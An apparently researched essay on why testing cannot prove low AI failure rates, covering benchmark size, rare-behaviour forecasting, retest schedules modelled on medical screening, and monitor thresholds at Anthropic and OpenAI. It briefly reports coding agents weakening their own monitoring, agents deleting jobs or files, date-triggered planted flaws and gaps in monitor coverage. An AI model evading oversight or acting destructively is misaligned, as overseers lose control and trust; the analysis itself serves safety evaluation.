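Public safety benchmarks are too small to detect rare failures reliably. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines eight sets of prompts that testers use to provoke harmful answers. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 on average would have a 73.1% chance of a perfect score on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, and a 59.4% chance on AdvBench. Getting that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, but the largest set has 2,100. For a failure rate of 1%, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight sets have at least that many.

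All of these figures apply only if the test runs resemble real use. Prompts written to provoke harm don't resemble it, so a bound from a red-team benchmark applies to prompts of that kind and can't simply be multiplied by a product's daily traffic. The result also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies measured failure rates by expected traffic under three definitions, the broadest of which includes gibberish. GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.1% of answers, while Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse 14.1% of the time, so either model can look much worse depending on the definition.

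Testers also rarely fix the number of runs in advance. They check the results as they arrive and stop when satisfied. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a stopping rule. After each run, the tester updates an upper bound on the chance that the next input will produce a previously unseen kind of failure, and can stop once the bound falls below a chosen threshold. The method limits the probability of stopping too early, however often the tester checks the results. In its simplest form, it requires inputs drawn independently from one unchanging distribution.

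Delayed failures make that requirement a problem for both the stopping rule and the rule of three. A million five-minute runs without a failure put a very low upper bound on the failure rate of five-minute runs, but they don't limit how often failures could occur in the sixth hour of a longer run.

### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

The same arithmetic applies to certifying aircraft software, where the targets are stricter. Civil aviation commonly requires less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing such a claim would take. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours. The expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million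 years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

Those figures assume a constant failure rate. Butler and Finelli note that the problem gets harder if the rate changes with time, because the tester has to put the system into the state it would have at each age and estimate a separate rate for that age.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, also considered extrapolating from the debugging record. Each bug that programmers remove makes a program more reliable, so one might fit a trend to predict the failure rate after the last repair. For one experimental program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation target, and that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Testing finds common faults before rare ones, so each successive repair takes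 more testing and improves reliability less. In a command and control system they analysed, total test time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold.

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what someone with no initial opinion about the failure rate can conclude from a run without failures. In their analysis, after t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, it must already have run for a billion hours without failing.

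Stronger confidence has to come from evidence other than the test. Littlewood and Strigini examined the other sources of evidence and found each limited. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and we start from the same assumption of ignorance, the chance that it succeeds again is only 11/12. Backup versions written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A mathematical proof covers a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Combining such evidence supports stronger claims, but Littlewood and Strigini thought these would still be too weak for the most critical systems.

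*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) reviewed the conflicting responses to the argument about twenty years later. Some practitioners reject failure probabilities for design faults and want better engineering practices instead. Others have cited the impossibility of the test as a reason to keep certifying software by how its developers built it. Littlewood and Strigini answer that a dispute over which practices prevent more accidents is a dispute about probabilities. That seems right, but the standards haven't settled the disagreement. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at its most demanding safety level, while accepting that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

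The limit beyond which testing is useless depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. Littlewood and Strigini never proposed a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, although the 2011 review notes that their original paper was often read that way. By 2011, faster and cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and doubts had shifted to whether the test environment was realistic and whether the program that judged the results could be trusted.

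I think the strongest reply for AI testing starts from the possibility that the system has no faults.

In the worked example, the tester was already 90% sure that the fault didn't exist, which is why seventy copy-days without a failure were enough to reduce the chance that it existed to 1.1%. A fault that doesn't exist will never cause a failure, however long people use the system, so the chance that this fault ever does harm is also at most 1.1%. The reply works best for a specific fault, such as a bug in deleting old reasoning. It is much harder to defend a high probability that a large language model has no dangerous behaviour of any kind.

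Researchers have developed this reply into a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only beliefs they can defend, for example 90% confidence that the chance of catastrophe is below one in 1,000. Many prior distributions fit such a statement, and the method uses whichever gives the most pessimistic conclusion, as *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) describes. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies the method to autonomous vehicles and warns that no single prior is the worst case for every question. An assumption that is cautious about the failure rate may be optimistic about the chance of a year without failure. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the worst case for the probability that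 software will keep running without failure.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when test runs may not be independent, more clean runs can eventually reduce an assessor's confidence. If a system has a nonzero failure rate, independent runs should eventually produce a failure, so a very long clean record starts to suggest that the runs are near-copies of one another and prove little. The effect disappears if the assessor gives some probability to the system having no fault, because that would also explain the clean record.

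### How the hazard changes during an agent's task

The most extensive data on how an agent's hazard changes over time concern ordinary failure at a task. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, gives agents tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a human needs to complete them, and reports the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that a constant hazard could explain the results. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. The 50% length is therefore the agent's half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success.

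Under the model, an agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about 0.32 times as long as its half-life. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeds 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks and 50% of the time on 59-minute tasks, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Higher reliability requires much shorter tasks. An agent with a half-life of one hour reaches 99% only on tasks of about 52 seconds, and 99.9% on tasks of about five seconds. Ord suggested that success rates fall this way because a long task is a series of smaller ones, and failing any of them means failing the whole task.

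Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with Weibull curves and found k below 1 for every model, which suggested that the hazard falls as a task goes on. k was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted the result and withdrew his hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He also pointed out that the data are weak evidence about high reliability. The Weibull curve and METR's own curve fit about equally well, but the Weibull estimate of the task length for 99% success is a twentieth of METR's.

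Reading the fitted curves this way has a flaw, which Ord raised in a footnote in 2025. If half of all tasks carry a constant 50% chance of failure per hour and the other half a constant 10%, then 30% of runs fail in the first hour. The surviving runs are mostly on the easier tasks, so only about 24% of them fail in the second hour. The overall hazard falls even though the hazard within each task is constant. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of the kind METR fits can never rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

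Repeated runs of the same task can help to separate the two explanations. If the hazard is constant, a model is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task of the same kind. If the hazard rises, it is less likely to succeed at the two-hour task. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model in METR's run-by-run data. For the five leading models in the earlier of two data releases, comparing runs launched at different times suggested that the hazard rises over at least part of the range.

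That finding is fragile, because it disappeared in the later release when Zhao separated tasks with measured human times from those with estimated times. It also depends on the assumption that a long task behaves like a short one continued, which cannot be checked with this data because no task appears at more than one length. As tasks take humans longer, their difficulty for agents may rise faster than their length. Running the same task at several lengths would test this better than more curve-fitting. Until someone does that, testers have no good grounds for assuming that many short runs can replace long ones. The finding also concerns failure at tasks, which is different from dangerous behaviour.

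### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

Some dangerous behaviours appear only after a very large number of requests, however quickly those requests arrive. An ordinary test records only whether each answer was harmful, so if all 1,000 queries in a test get safe answers, the 1,000 results are identical. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from the same queries by estimating each one's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model would show the behaviour if it answered that query again. They can sample many answers and count the harmful ones, or calculate the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful answer. Queries that all produced safe answers may have elicitation probabilities ranging from one in a million to one in 100.

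The forecast uses only the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. Jones and colleagues transform each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot it against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, suggests the points should lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives an estimate of the highest score in a much larger sample.

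The worst query's −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, −log₁₀ p has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Two more tenfold increases take it to 2.7 and then 1.8, so the worst query in 100,000 should produce the behaviour about once in 60 attempts.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated queries seeking harmful information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. Some forecasts were much further off, since the average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. The method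 underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

Most of these experiments tracked the probability of one specific sentence, which takes little compute but covers only part of what a user might receive. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. They also forecast how often different standing instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. In the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the small sample had made the bad answer the more likely one, the error averaged 0.14 on the probability scale, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. The gain is modest, and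 multiple-choice answers may not predict how a model behaves as an agent.

If a model's probability of giving a harmful answer to a query is around one in 10,000, ordinary sampling needs about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing even one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can estimate a probability that small with 500 samples. It draws answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then reweights them by how likely the real model was to give them. The queries tested must still represent real traffic. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports that its estimates of a rare behaviour, severe overuse of computing resources, varied substantially with the mix of prompts.

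The forecasts by Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and later queries come from one distribution. They never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, since checking a forecast for billions of queries would mean generating billions of queries. A small trial with real users could supply representative queries, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that it would not cover changes over time. This limit is decisive for delayed failures. An agent that deletes files only when its disk is full has an elicitation probability of practically zero on every query sent to a fresh copy. Extrapolating to a billion fresh copies would still not predict the deletions, because none of those copies would have a full disk.

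## How often to repeat a screening test

A clean test result before release applies only to the system as it was then. An agent may later fill its memory or meet conditions its testers never thought of, so a developer has to test again after release and decide how often. Medical researchers have studied this question since the 1960s, because tumours and infections can also be present for some time before any test finds them.

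### From detectable to harmful

A growing tumour becomes large enough for a test to find before it causes symptoms. The time between these two points is its detectable window, which cancer researchers call the sojourn time. Bae (2014), in *Methodological issues for determining intervals of subsequent cancer screening*, traces the idea to a 1969 paper by Zelen and Feinleib. If a screen finds the tumour during the window, the lead time is the time from that screen until symptoms would have appeared. If a tumour becomes detectable in January 2024 and would cause symptoms in January 2026, a screen that finds it in January 2025 gives a lead time of one year, out of a possible two.

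Some cancers are found between scheduled screens, in people whose last result was clean. The last screen may have missed a tumour that was already detectable, in which case a more sensitive test would have helped. Or the tumour may have become detectable only after that screen, in which case only an earlier next screen could have caught it.

The right interval therefore depends on how fast the disease develops. Bae reports that small liver cancers take about five months to grow from 1 cm to 3 cm, and that South Korea's national programme screens people at high risk every six months. Bowel cancer screening can be much less frequent. In a German study that Bae cites, none of 533 people with a clear first colonoscopy developed bowel cancer over an average of 11.9 years, and the researchers considered an interval of at least five years appropriate.

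The window is hard to measure because doctors treat a tumour once they find it, so they can't see how it would have developed. A common estimate, set out in *A note on the catch-up time method*, divides the share of people who have a detectable tumour by the share who would develop symptoms each year without screening. If the shares are 0.4% and 0.2%, the average window is two years. But if the test found only half of the detectable tumours, 0.8% of people have one and the average window is four years.

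Geurts, Aarts and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the duration of the preclinical detectable phase in cancer screening*, found this ambiguity in real data. One method estimated a window of two years and a sensitivity of 75% from a French bowel cancer programme's data, while two others estimated about five years and 50% from the same data. An AI developer would face the same problem, and would need to count both the faults that scheduled tests found and those that surfaced between tests.

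### Testing too early

A test's sensitivity can also change a great deal during one illness. Kucirka, Lauer and colleagues (2020), in *Variation in False-Negative Rate…*, pooled seven studies with 1,330 nose and throat samples from people with COVID-19. They estimated how often a PCR test, which detects the virus's genetic material, would miss an infection on each day after it began.

| Days since infection | False negatives | 95% interval |
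|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 67% | 27–94% |
| 5 (typical start of symptoms) | 38% | 18–65% |
| 8 | 20% | 12–30% |
| 21 | 66% | 54–77% |

About 11.2% of people who lived with an infected person caught the virus. A negative test on day 3 lowers a household member's chance of infection only to 10.9%, while one on day 5 lowers it to about 4.5%. The early figures are rough because few studies tested people before they had symptoms, and some of the late negatives may come from people who had already cleared the virus. Most of the studies also included only people who tested positive at least once, so the true false-negative rates may be higher.

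A single sensitivity figure for an AI evaluation can hide the same pattern. If a fault needs two weeks of accumulated notes before it affects an agent's behaviour, a behavioural test on the day of release will miss it, just as a PCR test on day 1 can miss an infection.

Airport screening shows how much a single check misses when people arrive at different stages of infection. In *Estimated effectiveness of symptom and risk screening to prevent the spread*, Gostic, Gomez and colleagues (2020) modelled checks for fever, cough and known exposure to COVID-19. Their best case for a growing epidemic assumed that every traveller went through checks at both departure and arrival, and that only 5% of infections never caused a fever or cough. Even then, the checks caught a median of 30% of infected travellers (95% range 10% to 53%).

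These checks could not detect nearly two thirds of the infected travellers. Most of those missed had not yet developed symptoms and did not know they had been exposed, but some would never develop a fever or cough. Records of real travellers fit this. Among 104 imported cases for which Gostic and colleagues had dates of both travel and symptom onset, 75 people (72%) developed symptoms after the day they travelled.

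Screening does worse in a growing epidemic because more of the infected travellers caught the virus recently. A fast-growing AI product has a similar problem. If the number of agents in use doubles every month and none are retired, only a quarter are more than two months old. A one-off test of a random sample would reveal little about a fault that takes three months to appear.

A better test helps only up to a point. In *A fundamental limit to the effectiveness of traveller screening with molecular tests*, Bubar, Middleton and colleagues (2025) modelled a test that gave instant results and never missed an infection above its detection limit. It caught only 47.8% of travellers with COVID-19 and 10.5% of those with Ebola, because the rest were mostly too newly infected. For COVID-19, it could prevent 40.2% of later transmission, less than the share of infected travellers it caught, because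 those it missed tended to have more of their infectious period left. Counting the faults that an AI test finds could likewise overstate how much harm it prevents, if it tends to find them late.

### Trading sensitivity for frequency

Repeated testing gives a developer more chances to catch a fault before it does serious harm. Suppose a fault is detectable for D days before it does that harm, the developer tests every I days, and each test during those D days finds the fault with probability s. Assume also that the fault is equally likely to become detectable at any point between two tests.

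If the window D is shorter than the interval I between tests, it contains one test with probability D/I and otherwise none. The chance of detection is therefore sD/I, where s is the test's sensitivity. For a ten-day window, a monthly test with a sensitivity of 0.9 has a 30% chance of detecting the fault (0.9 × 10/30), and a perfect monthly test would have a chance of only one in three.

For longer windows, write D/I as m + f, where m is a whole number and f is the fraction left over. Every window contains at least m tests, and a share f of windows contain one more. If a miss on one test doesn't affect the next, the probability of detection is

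P = 1 − (1 − s)^m (1 − fs)

With a weekly test and a ten-day window, m is 1 and f is 3/7. If the test's sensitivity is 0.6, the first test catches 60% of faults. Three sevenths of the remaining faults get a second test, which catches 60% of them. This adds 10 percentage points, bringing the total to about 70%. The weaker test therefore catches more than twice as many faults as the better monthly one, but it has to be run more than four times as often. *Breast cancer screening with mammography in women aged 40–49 years* simulates screening on much the same assumptions, with a fixed window and independent misses.

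Delays in acting on a result shorten the useful part of the window. If a company needs three days to review a positive result and switch the system off, only tests in the first seven days can prevent the harm. The weekly test then catches 60% and the monthly test 21%. Every window is sure to contain a useful test only if the interval between tests plus the response time is no longer than the window.

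Real windows also vary in length. *Estimation of screening test (Hemoccult®) sensitivity in colorectal cancer mass screening* estimates an average window of about two years for bowel cancer with a stool test. If window lengths follow an exponential distribution, about 40% of windows last less than a year, so even an annual test could miss some cancers completely. If windows in the AI example also follow an exponential distribution, with an average of ten days, detection by the weekly test falls from 70% to 54%. Detection by the monthly test falls only from 30% to 29%, so weekly testing still detects more, but by a smaller margin.

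The COVID-19 pandemic prompted researchers to compare frequency and sensitivity in much more detail. Larremore, Wilder and colleagues (2021), in *Test sensitivity is secondary to frequency and turnaround time for COVID-19 screening*, simulated 10,000 infections and two tests, one of which needed 100 times as much virus to give a positive result. Weekly testing reduced total infectiousness by 62% to 66%, and testing every 14 days reduced it by 45% to 47%, with little difference between the two tests. The speed of results mattered more than the test's sensitivity. In one simulated case, testing on day 6 and isolating immediately prevented 65% of the person's infectiousness, but waiting two days for the result cut that to 31%.

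The less sensitive test did well because the virus multiplies quickly. It takes roughly a day to grow from the level the better test can detect to the level the weaker one can detect, and people become infectious only at a higher level still. Someone the weaker test misses on Monday may well test positive on Tuesday. The finding applies to AI only if the fault also becomes easier to detect as it develops.

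Sensitivity mattered more in *Assessment of SARS-CoV-2 Screening Strategies to Permit the Safe Reopening*, which modelled 5,000 students over an 80-day semester. Testing every three days with 70% sensitivity still led to fewer infections (379) than testing weekly with 90% sensitivity (1,118). But raising the sensitivity of the weekly test from 70% to 90% prevented 722 infections, while the same improvement in a daily test prevented only 13. A developer who can't test often therefore has more reason to use a sensitive test.

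Frequent testing also produces more false positives. If a test wrongly flags a harmless system 2% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 22% with monthly tests and 65% with weekly tests. The developer has to consider this when setting the alarm threshold.

### When every test misses the same fault

The 70% figure is correct only if a second test has a 60% chance of finding a fault that the first one missed. If the test always misses the same 40% of faults, a second test finds nothing new. Detection then falls to 60%, since every ten-day window contains at least one weekly test.

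That is still twice the result of the monthly test, so more frequent testing does better even when misses are correlated. But correlated misses limit how much it can help. The table gives the share of faults caught when every window lasts ten days.

| Interval | s = 0.9, independent misses | s = 0.9, fully correlated | s = 0.6, independent misses | s = 0.6, fully correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
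| 30 days | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| 7 days | 94% | 90% | 70% | 60% |
| 1 day | over 99.9% | 90% | 99.99% | 60% |

A mediocre daily test would catch practically everything if its misses were independent, but it does no better than the same test run weekly if they are fully correlated. In practice, misses may be partly correlated. Suppose a test can never find 30% of faults and finds each of the others six times out of seven. Its overall sensitivity is again 60%, and running it weekly catches 64% of faults.

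Kucirka and colleagues warned that repeating a PCR test may not help if some people shed less virus, because the test would tend to miss the same people each time. They cite a patient whose nasal swabs were negative throughout the illness, although a sample from the windpipe tested positive.

Other patients did benefit from a repeat. *Insight into the practical performance of RT-PCR testing for SARS-CoV-2* examined 60 people with symptoms whose infection was eventually confirmed. The first PCR test found 43 of them, the second found 12 more and the third found two. The other three never tested positive by PCR but later had antibodies. The second test found about the same share of the 17 people missed by the first as the first had found in the whole group, which is what we would expect if the tests' errors were independent. However, some people had their first test before symptoms began, so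 the second may have succeeded because the infection had progressed.

For AI systems, the value of repeating a test depends on why it missed the fault. A model may have a small chance of answering a question harmfully but happen to answer safely during the test. Sampling more answers may then reveal the fault, because these misses are close to independent. But if the test never creates the condition that triggers the behaviour, every repeat will miss it.

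In this way, a test could have missed the idle-session bug in Claude Code, or the security flaws planted to appear only in 2024, however many times it was repeated. A sensitivity of 60%, measured across many kinds of fault, may therefore mean that the test reliably finds 60% of them and never finds the rest.

A developer could check whether repeated runs miss the same faults by planting known faults in test copies of a system and running the evaluation twice on each copy. If each run detects 60% of the faults and misses are independent, about 16% of the faults will go undetected in both runs, compared with 40% if the runs always miss the same faults. The check covers only faults that the developer thought to plant, so it may underestimate how often repeated runs all miss a real fault.

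When repeat runs of a test mostly miss the same faults, adding a different kind of test is more useful than running the first one again. Two tests that each catch 60% of faults together catch 84% if their misses are independent. The tests could differ in session length, the contents of the agent's memory or the detection method. Rewording the same short prompts would probably make much less difference.

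### What should prompt a new test

The schedule for retesting a deployed system needs to account for whatever could bring a fault closer to appearing. Elapsed time is the simplest measure, but a system can also change when its developer edits its instructions or gives it a new tool, and an agent with memory changes as it works.

| Reason to test again | Faults to look for | What the test should include |
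|---|---|---|
| A set time has passed | Failures linked to dates, news or changes in outside services | The current date and up-to-date inputs |
| The developer has updated the model, its instructions or the surrounding software | Faults introduced by the change | The same tasks on the old and new versions, then later repeats |
| The system has new tools or permissions | Dangerous actions that were previously impossible | Tasks that use the new tools, including cases where a tool fails |
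| The agent's memory has grown by a set amount | Behaviour learned from accumulated notes | A copy of the agent with its real memory |

Testing only when the model changes would leave large gaps, since neither the idle-session bug nor Anthropic's instruction to keep answers short involved a new model. Some faults appear only some time after an update, so each update should start a series of tests, with the later ones run on copies that have been in use for a while.

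Testing at fixed time intervals can work poorly for faults that build up with use. Suppose a harmful habit becomes detectable 500 notes before it causes serious harm. An agent that writes ten notes a day takes 50 days to write that many, while one that writes 100 a day takes only five. A weekly test is certain to fall within the 50 days but has only a 5/7 chance of falling within the five. Testing after every 250 notes would test both agents twice in that period.

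Shao and colleagues used this kind of schedule, testing self-training models every ten training steps. The models' safety declined gradually, so a change too small to notice in one test could be clear a few tests later. When the decline is gradual, a frequent but fairly insensitive test works well, as it did in Larremore and colleagues' model. But if a date triggers the dangerous behaviour, behavioural tests run before that date won't show a similar gradual change.

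Published rules mostly tie re-testing to changes in what a model can do. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since replaced, required a new comprehensive assessment of a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar techniques.

Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to send regulators an updated report at least every six months on the risks of their most capable models already on the market. They also agree to update it sooner after material changes, such as access to new tools. They can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed.

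Six months may be a reasonable interval for reviewing gradual changes in capability, but a six-monthly test with a sensitivity of 0.9 has only about a 5% chance of catching a fault with a ten-day window in time. The window would have to last more than three months for the test to have a 50% chance. The exemption for unchanged models creates another gap, because a delayed failure can appear in a model that nobody has changed.

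## Where to set the alarm threshold, and how to count what it misses

A monitor that reads every session leaves no gap between tests. But it has to judge a huge number of sessions, almost all harmless, and people have to investigate the ones it flags. The alarm threshold the developer chooses determines how many harmful sessions go undetected and how much time reviewers spend on harmless ones.

### When harmful sessions are rare

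Suppose an AI product handles 10 million sessions a day and 10 of them are harmful. Its monitor flags 90% of harmful sessions and 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day it flags 9 harmful sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about one alarm in 1,100 is real.

A monitor with perfect sensitivity would add only one true alarm a day to that total. False alarms outnumber true ones because there are a million harmless sessions for every harmful one. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about nine in every 10 million harmless sessions.

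Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but how many more harmful sessions the monitor misses depends on how much the scores of harmful and harmless sessions overlap. The table assumes that both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, spaced so that the second row matches the example.

| Harmless sessions flagged | False alarms a day | Sensitivity | Harmful sessions caught a day | Share of alarms that are real |
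|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 98% | 9.8 | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 90% | 9.0 | 0.09% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 74% | 7.4 | 0.7% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 54% | 5.4 | 5% |
| 0.0001% | 10 | 35% | 3.5 | 26% |

Real scores may not follow bell curves this far from the average, so a developer has to measure the false-positive rate. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million harmless sessions with no false alarms.

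If harmful and harmless sessions look alike, no threshold can separate them. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) gives ½ + ½TV as the exact upper limit on balanced accuracy for a monitor that reads one session at a time. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful sessions the monitor flags and the share of harmless sessions it passes, so guessing scores 50%. TV (total variation distance) is 0 when the two kinds of session are statistically identical and 1 when they never overlap.

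Xu tested nine language models on sessions in which an assistant stated a personal detail that might belong to another customer. When the wrong detail was as plausible as the right one, the models scored about 50%, which was the best possible. When it was plainly the wrong kind of detail, such as a blood type given as a delivery address, a 20-line program scored 100% but the models averaged 60.9%. In a further comparison, telling the models what to check raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. Better instructions can therefore reduce both misses and false alarms, whereas moving the threshold reduces one by increasing the other. The newest models tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4, are now old. Xu found no sign that stronger models did better, though a test of nine models could reveal only a large effect.

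### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

A developer can derive the threshold from what each error costs. Let q be the probability that a session is harmful, given its score. Passing the session has an expected cost of q × M, where M is the cost of a miss. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − q) × F, where F is the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is cheaper when

q > F / (F + M)

If a false alarm costs $10 of a reviewer's time and a miss does $1 million of damage, the monitor should flag any session with more than about a one in 100,000 chance of being harmful.

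Most monitors' scores are not probabilities, so the developer also needs the share of sessions that are harmful, p. By Bayes' rule, the monitor should flag a session when its score is at least

[(1 − p) / p] × (F / M)

times as common among harmful sessions as among harmless ones. In the example, the first factor is about a million and the second is one in 100,000, so the threshold belongs where a score is ten times as common among harmful sessions. With the bell curves from the table, the monitor would then flag 95% of harmful sessions and 0.33% of harmless ones. Each day, reviews would cost about $330,000 and misses about $490,000. The original threshold costs less in reviews but more overall, at $1.1 million a day.

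Few developers could carefully review 33,000 alarms a day. A team that can handle only about 100 has to use the threshold in the fourth row of the table, where the monitor misses nearly half the harmful sessions. By the same formula, that threshold would be right only if a miss cost about 110 times as much as a false alarm, or $1,100. A developer who sets the threshold to suit the size of the review team is therefore assuming a cost for each miss, perhaps without meaning to.

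The harm from a miss also depends on what happens after onset. If a fault does slight harm in every session once it has started, the monitor has repeated chances to detect it. Even at 54% sensitivity, it would miss five such sessions in a row only 2% of the time if the misses were independent. When an agent deletes the only copy of some data, the monitor has one chance to catch it, so irreversible actions justify a much lower threshold.

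*ScopeJudge* (2026) tests monitors that check a security-testing agent's actions before they run. A miss lets the agent act outside its permitted scope, while a false alarm sends a legitimate action to a person, who may become careless after too many false alarms. The paper therefore recommends two settings. One keeps sensitivity high at low cost, and the other raises sensitivity as far as possible before false alarms greatly outnumber true ones.

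### A cheap check before an expensive one

Adding a second, more accurate check can remove many false alarms at modest cost. Suppose the first stage flags 95% of harmful sessions and 1% of harmless ones. Of the 10 million sessions in the example, it passes on about 100,000, including 9.5 of the 10 harmful ones. The second stage reads only those and flags harmful and harmless sessions at the same rates as the first. Reviewers then receive about nine true alarms and 1,000 false ones, a tenth of the original number of false alarms for the same sensitivity. If the second stage costs 100 times as much per session as the first, running both this way costs about 2% as much as running the second stage on every session.

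The overall sensitivity is the product of the two stages' sensitivities, here 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. The second stage checks only the sessions that the first stage flags, so a first stage with 60% sensitivity limits the whole system to 60%, however good the second stage is. This is a reason to set the first threshold low. The developer also has to measure the second stage on sessions that the first stage flagged, because a harmless session that triggers one check may also trigger the other.

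Claude Code's auto mode involves the same trade-off. Its later checks remove most of the first stage's false alarms, but they also dismiss a few of the data thefts that the first stage caught.

The cheap stage can use fixed text-matching rules instead of a language model. *StepShield* (2026) uses such rules to settle 74.2% of an agent's steps and sends the rest to a model that costs $0.0003 per step, which cuts the monitoring cost by 74.2%. The saving barely changes when the share of harmful steps rises from 1% to 20%. But the model never reads the steps that the rules confidently pass, so any harmful step among them goes unnoticed.

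Another option that takes little compute is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes earlier work in which a probe screened requests for a language model. The combination kept most of the language model's performance and used little more compute than the probe alone.

In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the two-stage system that monitors its staff's use of Claude. In the first stage, one monitor reads only what the model writes, and another also reads the prompts. Each flagged around 1% of ordinary traffic. The second stage discards 95% of the flags from the monitor that also reads prompts. Researchers then review about 50 trajectories a week by hand.

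Two incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs triggered the first stage but never reached a researcher. Anthropic thinks the second stage probably dropped them because it concentrates on routes to catastrophe. The company also admits it regularly changes the second-stage filters without measuring how many true cases they miss.

Sampling happens before either stage, and it also misses cases. Anthropic's prompt-reading monitor covers 25% of the exchanges in which common coding agents take actions, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on a later edition of the report, notes that the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

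### OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described its monitor for the coding agents its staff use. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor runs on the model GPT-5.4 Thinking. It reads the whole session, including the agent's written reasoning and tool calls, assigns a category and a severity level, and sends suspicious cases to people.

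The monitor had covered tens of millions of trajectories in five months. It did not cover less than 0.1% of traffic, mainly from custom or local set-ups, but even that share could leave up to 10,000 trajectories unmonitored in every 10 million. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, or roughly seven a day, and many of those came from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for serious cases such as an agent consistently scheming against its operators.

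The review takes place within 30 minutes of a session ending, so the detection lag is short for short tasks. But the runs in Anthropic's 2026 incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours, and a monitor that waited for such a run to finish could report a harmful action more than a day late. OpenAI has said that faster review might eventually let it check actions before they happen.

OpenAI acknowledged that an agent's reasoning and tool records reveal some kinds of misbehaviour more easily than others. It also said it could not yet confidently measure the false-negative rate on real traffic. The monitor scored perfectly in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI considered that test easier than real use in several respects. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* reports two later cases, disclosed in October 2026, in which agents weakened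 their own monitoring. Neither case reached the highest severity level.

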